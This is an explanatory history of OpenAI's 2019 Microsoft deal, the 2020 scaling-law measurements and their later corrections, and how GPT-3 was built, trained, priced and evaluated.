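The new structure mattered more for letting OpenAI sell part ownership of a business. In 2017 Altman had been able to offer Microsoft publicity and shared technology. By 2019 he could also offer a stake, which removed one of the main objections in the January 2018 emails, that Microsoft paid for the hardware and got little back.

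### What changed at Microsoft

Scott testified at the trial, which GeekWire covered, that he heard about the new company over dinner with Altman in 2018. He learned that OpenAI was raising $500 million and that Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, was investing in the company. In March of that year, Scott had wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans, and he said he had been thinking of Hoffman. He still wanted to examine OpenAI's technology, finances and governance before committing.

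Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave his reasons for a deal in an email on June 12, 2019, to Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates, the company's co-founder. The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, and Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, credits the exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in AI. Much of the exhibit, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), is redacted. In the readable part, Scott wrote that he had been highly dismissive while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing to produce the most impressive "game-playing stunt", and that this had been a mistake. The laboratories, he wrote, had since used the infrastructure they built for games to make language models that Microsoft could not easily replicate.

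Scott's example was Google's BERT. Microsoft had the design, but its infrastructure was so inadequate that training a copy of the larger version, with 340 million parameters, took about six months. Google had already had BERT for at least six months when that work began, so it had a year to put the model into products and move on to bigger ones. Scott saw the results in Gmail's auto-complete and in Google Search, where one measure of question answering had jumped by 10 percentage points. He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. He wrote that the company had very smart people, but that its core deep learning teams were small and their ambitions "constrained".

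This is some of the best evidence against the claim that others could simply have bought what OpenAI had. Google had published the design and Microsoft could afford the training run, but Microsoft lacked machines and software that could handle a large training job, and people who had run one. The two students at Brown copied a model more than four times as large in the same year, but they used computing from Google and another group's code. Conviction also matters, since teams with bolder ambitions would presumably have built that infrastructure sooner.

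Nadella forwarded the email to Hood the same day and said it explained why he wanted the deal. Scott and Hood then asked Microsoft's board to approve $1 billion. In their memo, as GeekWire describes it, they said that Google had used its own training infrastructure to pull ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. Scott warned in an appendix that gaps in experience and talent would make an in-house programme "time-consuming and risky". He also argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer that would push the system hard enough to reveal what Microsoft had to build, an advantage Google already had.

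Gates would have preferred the slower route. Nadella said in a deposition that Gates wanted Microsoft "to just do our own", and he later recalled Gates telling him he would "burn this billion dollars", according to Fortune (2025). Nadella added that it had not been hard to convince people that the area was important. Scott remembered more resistance, and told the jury that most people at Microsoft had been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims, O'Brien reports. Nadella said that he and Scott drove the decision because they concluded that OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models was more promising than the other approaches of the time.

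### The terms of the deal

Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option to invest another $1 billion, in return for up to $20 billion of OpenAI LP's profits, or 20 times its investment. It became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing and agreed to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models. It also received an exclusive licence to sell one of those models for a year, during which OpenAI could not release the model as open source. When it announced the deal, OpenAI (2019) said that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would have changed its focus, so it would license some of its technology instead.

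According to Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, Altman stressed that the billion was cash, not credit for cloud services. But OpenAI had to buy its computing from Microsoft, so some of the cash was likely to come back, as Kahn pointed out that week. Hood expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from its capped share of the profits. The investment's net cost was therefore probably well below $1 billion. Judging by the projected loss, supplying OpenAI's computing in 2016 cost Microsoft less than half the list price.

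The deal also gave Microsoft a veto over changes to OpenAI LP's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or closure. These needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed more than half of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake, but the approval rule was based on contributions rather than ownership.

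If Microsoft's whole billion counted toward the 85 percent, other investors had put in only about $176 million between them. That is well short of the $500 million round that Scott had heard about, and hard to reconcile with the "very large appetite" that Brockman had described. It fits better with Nadella's claim at the trial, reported by GeekWire, that no one else had been willing to fund OpenAI. However, other investors might have put in more if Microsoft had not invested.

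### How far Microsoft believed in scaling

Microsoft (2019) said in its press release that the partnership would help "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence". Its internal case was more practical. The known parts of Scott's email and the board memo are mostly about Google's lead and Microsoft's infrastructure, and Scott's detailed example is BERT rather than GPT-2.

If larger language models had turned out hardly better than GPT-2, Microsoft's share of the profits would probably have been worthless, and the licence not worth much more. But Microsoft would still have owned a supercomputer and had engineers who had learned to build one for a demanding customer. Much of the memo's argument would have held up, so a board member could have voted for the deal while doubting the scaling hypothesis.

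Some outsiders saw no point in the deal. Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project" and noted that Microsoft already had one of the most respected private research institutions in the world.

Nadella's testimony suggests that Microsoft invested because it believed in OpenAI's work. He told the jury that the decision was a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI. It had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams and depend on an outside laboratory for much of its core technology. He said that the return could just as easily have been zero. That was a lot to give up and risk for a prestigious cloud customer. But Nadella had reason to remember the investment as bold, because his company was on trial and ChatGPT had vindicated the choice years earlier.

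Fear of Google most likely made Microsoft willing to spend heavily in 2019, and Nadella's and Scott's opinion of the GPT work probably helped them choose OpenAI over Gates's plan to build in-house. The redacted parts of the email could show that either factor mattered more than this account suggests.

The size of the deal also suggests limited conviction. Microsoft, which Kahn described as one of the world's most valuable technology companies, could afford to lose $1 billion. Musk had called for billions a year, but Microsoft paid one billion and kept the right to add another, which suited an investor that wanted to see results first. OpenAI had few language results to show Microsoft, mainly the scores of four GPT-2 models, and did not publish its measurements of how performance improves with scale until January 2020.

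## The scaling-law measurements of January 2020

Six months after the Microsoft deal and four months before it announced GPT-3, OpenAI published *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020), which its page for the paper dates January 23. The paper gives formulas, known as scaling laws, for how a language model's loss falls as the model, its training text and its training compute grow. These formulas bear directly on the case for conviction, because a company that can calculate the result of an expensive experiment in advance needs much less faith to pay for it.

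### Baidu's learning curves

Researchers at Baidu, where Amodei had worked on speech, had made similar measurements two years earlier. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained leading networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on random slices of each dataset. The slices started at as little as 0.1 percent of the dataset and roughly doubled each time. For each slice, the researchers searched for the network size that made the fewest errors on examples kept out of training. The work used about 50 years of GPU time.

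In all four fields the error followed a power law, which means that multiplying the data by a fixed factor always cut the error by the same percentage. The formula is

error = α × m^β,

where m is the number of training examples, α is a constant and β is a negative exponent that sets how fast the error falls. Most theory had predicted a β of −0.5 or −1. The Baidu team measured values between −0.07 and −0.35. At −0.35, ten times as much data removes 55 percent of the error, and at −0.07 it removes only 15 percent. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), found that language tasks had the poorer exponents, and used the curves to estimate how much data each field would need to reach a target accuracy.

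Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues concluded that adding data and computing power was a "lower-risk complement" to the search for new designs, which they said often depended on "unreliable epiphany". They pointed to earlier examples of the pattern in a 2001 study by Banko and Brill of how programs choose between easily confused words, and in the speech system that Amodei had helped build.

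The Baidu curves mostly described the effect of data. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), a thesis that grew out of parallel work, notes that earlier studies had looked at larger models but had not described the effect of size in a form that could predict errors. A laboratory with a fixed budget also needs to predict the effect of size, because it has to choose between a bigger model and more text.

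### What OpenAI varied

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out to fill this gap for transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. The training data ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset. They also varied the network's depth and width, the passage length and the batch size.

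The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A very wide model with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of the 48-layer shape OpenAI had used for GPT-2. The choice between a transformer and a recurrent network mattered more. Recurrent networks predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones, which supports Sutskever's view that recurrent networks could not make use of long text.

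Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law relating loss, measured in nats per token, to each of the three inputs. Each law applies only when the other inputs are not limiting the model's performance.

| Input | Fitted loss | Effect of doubling the input | Effect of ten times the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 5% lower loss | 16% lower |
| Tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 6% lower | 20% lower |
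| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 3% lower | 11% lower |

The compute law assumes that the laboratory picks the best model size for its compute budget. It held across eight orders of magnitude, from tiny experiments up to models the size of GPT-2, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. The team had no theory to explain this and warned that it was therefore hard to know when to trust the laws.

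### Advice to build larger models

Researchers usually trained a model until it had almost stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues found this wasteful, because a large model learns more from each token than a small one. They estimated that a model 2.7 times larger than a conventionally trained one would reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute, if training stopped when the larger model's loss was still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach.

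"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that the best model size N grows with compute C as N ∝ C^0.73, which leaves D ∝ C^0.27 for the data. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should make its model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. The paper suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." The Baidu team had found that datasets should grow faster than models, but it had asked a different question, which was how large a network must be to fit a given dataset.

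*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, cites this analysis as the reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than usual. One of the smaller GPT-3 models, with about 3 billion parameters, took roughly as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model about a tenth of its size.

OpenAI did not fully follow the formula. For GPT-3's compute budget and the batch size that Kaplan and colleagues recommended, it gives a model of about 310 billion parameters trained on some 150 billion tokens. GPT-3 was little more than half that size and was trained on twice as many tokens, 300 billion. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an essay that applied the January formulas to GPT-3 and its smaller versions, described this as "inefficiently much data".

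### Forecasting the loss of GPT-3

The GPT-3 paper has its own version of the compute law, fitted to models that OpenAI trained for that project:

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048.

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, give the same fit in a different form. A model trained with 1 petaflop/s-day of compute should have a loss of 2.57 nats. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.048, or 0.895, a cut of about 10 percent. The loss is then 2.30 nats at 10 petaflop/s-days, 2.06 at 100 and 1.84 at 1,000. For GPT-3's 3,640, the calculation is

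L = 2.57 × 3,640^−0.048 = 2.57 × 0.675 ≈ 1.73 nats.

At that loss, the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among five or six equally likely tokens. At this rate, halving the loss would take nearly two million times as much compute.

OpenAI published this fit together with the finished model, so only the January law is a forecast. It gives 1.76 nats for the same compute. The two figures come from different collections of text, so their closeness is not a precise test. But the extrapolation was long. By the 6 × N × D rule, a standard run of the largest model in the January study took about 14 petaflop/s-days, and GPT-3 took some 270 times that. Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from the power law over the added range.

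The outcome was less certain beforehand than this success suggests. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their laws would eventually contradict each other. If a laboratory followed their advice, its data would grow so slowly that the compute law would at some point predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The two predictions crossed at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a loss of 1.7 nats, so the laws had to break down there or earlier. The team thought the crossing point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and GPT-3 was well inside the range where the forecast of its loss might fail.

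Outsiders had doubts too. Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that he had expected the curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters, even though he had read the scaling papers. A year after GPT-3, *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of the field, still called power laws only a good candidate because the studies had not statistically tested them against other formulas.

### What a lower loss would bring

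None of these formulas predicts what a model with a loss of 1.73 nats can do. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers would have to test whether a lower loss led to better results on useful tasks. They compared loss to economic growth, which is smooth in total but does not show which technologies are behind it.

OpenAI hoped GPT-3 would be capable of few-shot learning, which GPT-2 had done poorly. The main uncertainty was whether this ability would improve with scale as strongly as the loss had. Brown and colleagues wrote only that this was "plausible", and they presented GPT-3 as a test of the idea.

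The results show why nobody could have worked out the answer from the loss curve. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* plots the scores of GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions against their loss. On most kinds of task, scores improve fairly steadily as loss falls. On arithmetic and unscrambling words, they do not improve at first and then improve very fast. On a set of questions that people had written to fool language models, only the full-size GPT-3 had begun to make progress. The essay suggests that arithmetic and unscrambling are narrow skills that a model masters quickly once it has found the method. That may be right, but it does not help predict when a model will find it.

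LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. When OpenAI put worked examples in the prompt, the smallest model's accuracy fell by almost 20 percent, while GPT-3's rose by about 10 percent, to 86.4 percent. An experimenter who had tried the technique only on small models would have dropped it.

Other researchers had looked at LAMBADA and reached the opposite conclusion from OpenAI. They noted that a recent doubling of model size, from 8 billion to 17 billion parameters, had improved the score by only 1.5 percent, and argued that growing by further orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". The scaling laws suggest a different reading. If a doubling normally lowers the loss by 5 percent, a small gain is to be expected and doesn't show that progress is ending. OpenAI's measurements gave it a reason to carry on after a disappointing step, although the strength of that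 reason depended on how closely loss was linked to ability.

### The 2022 correction

OpenAI's advice about model size turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. In the simplest of their three methods, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss for each budget. The best size grew as C^0.49, where C is compute. Their other methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. Parameters and data should therefore grow about equally, so with ten times the compute, the model should be roughly three times larger and train on roughly three times as much text.

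Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Engineers usually lower it gradually so that the model settles by the end of the run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for its models, and had used losses from partway through to estimate the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so training on less text looked worse than it was, which distorted the estimate of how the best model size grows with compute. Kaplan's team had tried other schedules and found that they made little difference by the end of training, but the problem affects only the losses measured partway through. Most of the team's models were also small, many with under 100 million parameters.

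DeepMind tested its own formula with a model called Chinchilla. It used the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher and 43.9 percent for GPT-3.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has become a common rule of thumb, and it shows what OpenAI could have done with GPT-3's compute. If D = 20N, then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so

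N = √(3.15 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁰.

That is about 50 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's size, and about 1 trillion tokens, more than three times its training text. To justify 175 billion parameters, OpenAI would have needed about 3.7 trillion tokens and about twelve times the compute.

The mistake raised GPT-3's loss by only about 0.016 nats compared with the best model for the same compute, according to a corrected version of DeepMind's loss formula that Epoch AI published in 2024. A laboratory with the better allocation could have matched GPT-3's loss with roughly 60 percent of the compute, and its model would have been much cheaper to run. Following Kaplan's formula exactly would have wasted more, so OpenAI did well to stop short of it.

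The MMLU scores also suggest that GPT-3's main weakness was not how its compute was split between model size and training data. Gopher had even more parameters per training token than GPT-3, yet it scored 16 points higher with less than twice the compute.

### Revisions since Chinchilla

The DeepMind paper also contained an error. Its third method implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which did not fit the other two methods or the Chinchilla model itself. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), the Epoch AI study behind the corrected formula, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published graph and repeated the fit. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and the reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with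 the other methods.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) instead attributes OpenAI's mistake to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out embeddings because this gave cleaner trends, but embeddings make up a large share of the parameters in very small models. Simulating models of Kaplan's sizes with DeepMind's formula, and counting parameters Kaplan's way, gave an exponent close to 0.73. On this account, the two groups could have seen the same underlying behaviour and still given opposite advice.

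Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that DeepMind's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but the ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 whichever count they used. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives from theory that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, and finds that the Chinchilla models fit this prediction.

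Other recent work partly restores the case for larger models. *Skaling* (2026) finds that the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as compute grows. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 60 times GPT-3's compute, a Chinchilla-type formula fitted to the same data gives a best ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter, while the new formula gives 20 to 40. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) concludes that when text runs short, a laboratory should use spare compute to train a larger model rather than to make more passes through the same text. Earlier advice favoured more passes, partly because it relied on DeepMind's faulty fit.

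Many developers now deliberately ignore the optimum. It gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a company that will run its model billions of times may prefer a smaller model trained for far longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter.

The scaling law for compute has held up better than the advice on how to allocate compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) collects published exponents, and GPT-3's 0.048 recurs in work from 2024 and 2025 on other data. The study's own runs suggest that the line is not quite straight, because the loss falls more slowly at larger scales. Researchers have also begun to develop the theory that the law lacked. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) bases its derivation on how much each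 additional word of context helps to predict the next one.

### Whether a forecast counts as an invention

The scaling laws were arguably a technical discovery. Before them, a laboratory planning a model 100 times larger than GPT-2 had to guess what its loss would be, how to shape the network and how to divide the compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues gave numerical answers to all three questions, and two of the answers were good. They also turned "bigger is better" into a testable prediction, so OpenAI would have known if GPT-3 had fallen short.

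The order of events supports the other reading, that the scaling laws recorded a belief OpenAI already held. Amodei, who guided the January study, had believed in scale since his time at Baidu, and both his memo and the Microsoft deal came before the paper. OpenAI may have had early versions of the curves when it made the deal, but the public part of Scott's case for investing did not rest on them.

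OpenAI's researchers probably made the measurements because they already believed in scaling, though they could still learn from the results. Few laboratories would have trained so many models to see how the loss changed unless they were thinking of building a much larger one. Curves alone were not enough, since Baidu published its results in 2017 and its researchers recommended scaling as the safer path, but OpenAI built GPT-3. This may be partly because Baidu's curves pointed to collecting more data rather than building giant models. Some of the knowledge also moved to OpenAI with Heewoo Jun, who co-authored both Baidu's paper and OpenAI's follow-up study of October 2020.

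Anyone could read the forecast in January 2020, so secrecy did not keep rivals out. But most of them could not have found the hardware and trained a competitor in the four months before GPT-3 was published.

The measurements made GPT-3's loss a calculated risk. OpenAI had good grounds to expect about 1.75 nats, though there was a real chance that the curve would bend before reaching it. It had much less reason to think the model would be worth tens of millions of dollars, because its value depended on abilities no formula covered. Jack Clark, who left OpenAI with Amodei to found Anthropic, told Big Technology that success had felt inevitable from the inside: "We've done scaling laws. We could see the path to the models getting good." But he was describing Anthropic's first months in 2021, when his colleagues had already seen what GPT-3 could do.

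## GPT-3: what was reused, what was new and what it cost

By early 2020 OpenAI had a forecast of GPT-3's loss and a partner to pay for the computing, but it still had to build the model. Brown and colleagues describe their approach as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2, with a bigger network, more varied text and longer training. That is a fair account of the network's design, but more than half of the paper's 31 authors worked on getting such a large model to train at all.

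### The network

GPT-3 learned by predicting the next token, as GPT-2 had, and OpenAI kept GPT-2's tokeniser, initialisation and placement of normalisation steps. GPT-3 has 96 layers instead of 48, and each layer represents a token as a list of 12,288 numbers instead of 1,600. The parameter count grows in proportion to the number of layers and to the square of the list length, so these two changes multiply it by 2 × 7.68² ≈ 118, which accounts for the growth from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. The context doubled to 2,048 tokens.

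The main design change was sparse attention. In an ordinary transformer layer, every token draws on every earlier token, so a full passage of 2,048 tokens involves about 2.1 million pairs. In half of GPT-3's layers, each token draws only on tokens within a band around it. OpenAI researchers had published this idea in 2019. Sparse attention probably made little difference to the total compute, because Brown and colleagues put the attention step at less than 10 percent of the compute in models like these.

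OpenAI left more new ideas out of GPT-3 than it put in. Brown and colleagues called the previous two years of innovation in language models "enormous" and thought several of the new techniques would very likely have improved GPT-3's scores, including BERT's method of reading the text on both sides of a word. They kept the plain design partly to study few-shot learning and partly to make a very large model simpler to build. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, called the architecture "magnificently obsolete" and said OpenAI kept it mostly for convenience, having already debugged the software for it.

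### Sifting the web again

The enlarged version of WebText held 19 billion tokens, far too few for a model that would read 300 billion. OpenAI therefore went back to Common Crawl, the web archive whose quality had put it off when it built GPT-2. It downloaded 45 terabytes of compressed text from 2016 to 2019 and trained a simple classifier to tell raw pages from text it considered good, which included WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books. The classifier gave every page a score s between 0 and 1. The program then drew a random number for each page and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − s. With the distribution that OpenAI chose, the chance of keeping a page works out as

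P(keep) = (2 − s)^−9.

OpenAI always kept a page with a score of 1. The chance of keeping a page was 42 percent at a score of 0.9, about 1 in 38 at 0.5, and 1 in 512 at 0. OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some that didn't resemble its examples of good writing. Because those examples included WebText, Reddit users' votes also indirectly shaped the selection from Common Crawl. OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, which shrank the datasets by about 10 percent on average.

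OpenAI drew more text from the sources it considered better, out of proportion to their size, even though this meant training the model on some of them several times.

| Source | Tokens | Share of available text | Share of training | Times read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
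| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 1% | 3% | 3.4 |

This was careful work, but other laboratories could have done it. Google had trained its T5 model on a cleaned-up Common Crawl in 2019, and Brown and colleagues published their filtering rule, including its exponent. They were less open about the two book collections, which they described only as "internet-based".

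### What the training run cost

Brown and colleagues calculated that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. That was nearly ten times the 382 petaflop/s-days they calculated for the largest version of T5, which had 11 billion parameters.

The most quoted price comes from a company that rents out GPUs. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, calculated for the cloud provider Lambda that the run would take 355 years on a single Nvidia V100, the type of GPU OpenAI used, and would cost $4.6 million at the lowest cloud price available. Those figures imply a speed of about 28 trillion operations a second:

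3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (2.8 × 10¹³ per second) ≈ 1.12 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 355 years.

Li's figures also imply a rent of about $1.48 an hour for each V100. Nvidia advertised a top speed of 125 trillion operations a second for the chip, so the estimate assumes less than a quarter of that speed. The bill would have varied in inverse proportion to the speed the software achieved. Gwern's figure of about $5 million is close to Li's.

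Cloud prices probably overstate what OpenAI paid. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that estimates based on cloud rental rates were, on average, about twice as high as those based on a detailed estimate of hourly computing costs. Developers usually own their machines or rent them on private terms, as OpenAI did with Microsoft.

Big Technology, however, reports that GPT-3 cost "tens of millions of dollars". The two figures are compatible if the larger one covers the whole project. The seven smaller versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained for comparison took only about 516 petaflop/s-days in total, which would add some $650,000 at Li's rates. Most of the difference must come from early experiments, abandoned runs, salaries and machines that stood idle or ran below full speed. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* gives a range of $80,000 to $1.6 million for a model with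 1.5 billion parameters, depending largely on how many runs the developer needs. Multiplying GPT-3's $4.6 million by the same factor of twenty gives $92 million. OpenAI did not repeat the full run, so a total well below that is plausible, though Brown and colleagues give no figure in dollars.

### The machine and the share of it

Microsoft announced the supercomputer it had built for OpenAI on May 19, 2020, the same month that OpenAI published GPT-3. Microsoft said the machine had more than 285,000 processor cores, 10,000 GPUs and a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection for each GPU server, and would rank among the five most powerful on the public TOP500 list. The Next Web's *Microsoft just built ‘one of the top five most powerful’ supercomputers* (2020) described it as the first result of the billion-dollar investment. According to GeekWire's reporting from the 2026 trial, the two companies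 had finished their first supercomputer within six months of that deal, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3.

At the speed Li assumed, 10,000 GPUs would complete 355 GPU-years of computation in 13 days. OpenAI used only part of a Microsoft cluster for GPT-3, so the run presumably took longer.

$5 million was a small sum for a company that had just received $1 billion. The share of OpenAI's computing that went to GPT-3 is better evidence of conviction. Big Technology puts it at 50 to 60 percent, and the GPUs used for GPT-3 were unavailable to the company's other researchers. Few organisations would give at least half of their main resource to one experiment, particularly when its leader saw only even odds that scaling would lead to very powerful AI.

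David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI in those years, described the choice in similar terms. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* (2024), he said his job had been to steer the company away from many small projects and towards a few "giant swings", whether or not the work was novel. He said OpenAI had conviction, but that it took results to make the direction clear. He also recalled waking up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, because he assumed Google was building the same thing and would finish first.

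### The bug that OpenAI left in

Web text contains many of the questions used to test language models, sometimes with the answers. OpenAI tried to remove them from its training text by deleting any run of 13 words that also appeared in a test, along with 200 characters on either side. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. OpenAI found the bug after GPT-3 had finished training, and Brown and colleagues wrote that retraining it was not feasible because of the cost.

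OpenAI tried to measure how much test questions in the training text had affected GPT-3's scores. For each test, it made a clean version without any question that might have appeared in that text, and compared the scores. In a quarter of the tests, this removed more than half of the questions, but the scores usually changed little. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the clean score was within half a percent of the full one. In several reading tests, the training text contained the passages but not the questions about them.

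Two results looked doubtful. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell by 3 percentage points on the clean questions, but it fell by a similar amount for a model 25 times smaller, which would have had much less room to memorise answers. The team also found 132 of the 273 Winograd schemas, a well-known pronoun test, in the training text. It marked both results with an asterisk and had to drop other tests altogether, including the Children's Book Test, WikiText-103 and One Billion Word, which had all featured in the GPT-2 results.

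At Li's price, a second run would have cost less than half a percent of Microsoft's investment. Machine time was probably the main obstacle, since GPT-3 was already using more than half of what OpenAI had. The company therefore had to accept whatever the first full run produced, which helps explain GPT-3's old-fashioned design and its reliance on measurements from small models. Because OpenAI did not train a second 175-billion-parameter model with ordinary attention or unfiltered text for comparison, nobody can say how much each ingredient contributed at full size.

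### Few-shot results by size

To test few-shot learning, OpenAI gave the model as many solved examples of a task as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100, followed by a new case to solve. The model's parameters did not change, so nothing it learned from the examples carried over to the next prompt. OpenAI also ran the same tests with one example and with none.

All eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture, so the differences between them come mainly from size. The table gives few-shot scores for four of them, and the last column gives the largest model's score without examples.

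| Test (score in percent) | 125M | 1.3B | 13B | 175B | 175B, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 7.0 | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 | 64.3 |
| SuperGLUE, average of eight language tasks | 50.2 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 73.2 | 58.2 |
| SAT analogies | 30.5 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 65.2 | 53.7 |
| Two-digit addition | 2.0 | 4.5 | 55.5 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 0.1 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 67.2 | 8.3 |
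| Reversing a word | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The TriviaQA result was the most impressive by the standards of the time. With no examples and no documents to consult, GPT-3 beat a T5 model that Google had fine-tuned to answer questions by 14 points. With 64 examples, it also beat a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents. College applicants had averaged 57 percent on the SAT analogies.

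SuperGLUE gives a better idea of how useful few-shot learning was. On the official test set, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, against 69.0 for BERT-Large fine-tuned on 125,000 examples. But GPT-3 had taken almost 600 times as much compute to train as BERT-Large, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. A customer with one task and plenty of labelled data still had good reason to prefer a smaller model. GPT-3's advantage was that one model could attempt all the tasks, and a user could give it a new one by typing a few lines.

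Comparing GPT-2 with the slightly smaller 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 helps separate the effect of size from that of better data and longer training. Without examples, the GPT-3 version answered 4.4 percent of factual questions in the Natural Questions test, compared with GPT-2's 4.1. On CoQA, which tests conversations about a document, it scored 65 to GPT-2's 55. Both scored about 63 percent on LAMBADA, but GPT-2 reached that score only with a filter that ruled out unlikely last words. The new text and training therefore helped. But going from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters raised the three scores to 14.6, 81.5 and 76.2, a much larger gain on Natural Questions and a somewhat larger one on the others.

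It isn't clear whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompts or recognised tasks it had seen in training. Its ability to translate must have come from training, because 64 example sentences are too few to learn French from. The evidence for learning is stronger in a task that involved removing symbols from words, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 got 8 percent right with no examples, 45 percent with one and 67 percent with a hundred, and the task is so artificial that it probably never appeared on the web. Memorisation also cannot explain much of the arithmetic. GPT-3 solved 80 percent of the three-digit additions in OpenAI's test, but when OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of these problems, it found only 17. GPT-3's mistakes included failing to carry a one.

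OpenAI also asked people to tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. For each model, about 80 Americans judged 25 short articles, roughly half of them genuine. They were right 76 percent of the time with the smallest model and 52 percent with GPT-3, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People did no better with articles of about 500 words.

### What GPT-3 could not do

Some abilities hardly improved with size. No version of GPT-3 could reverse the letters of a word. The full model scored 49.4 percent on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. This was no better than guessing, and rewording the question did not help. On high-school English exam questions, the model scored 47 percent, compared with 90 percent for the best fine-tuned system. It solved about a quarter of four-digit addition and subtraction problems and a tenth of five-digit ones. In longer texts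 it repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost coherence. It also had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.

Reusing GPT-2's design may have caused some of these failures. Brown and colleagues suspected that a model that reads in both directions would be better at comparing two sentences, and they expected such a model to beat GPT-3 after fine-tuning. GPT-3 also translated into Romanian far worse than earlier systems that had learned without paired texts, perhaps because its tokeniser came from GPT-2, whose training text was almost entirely English.

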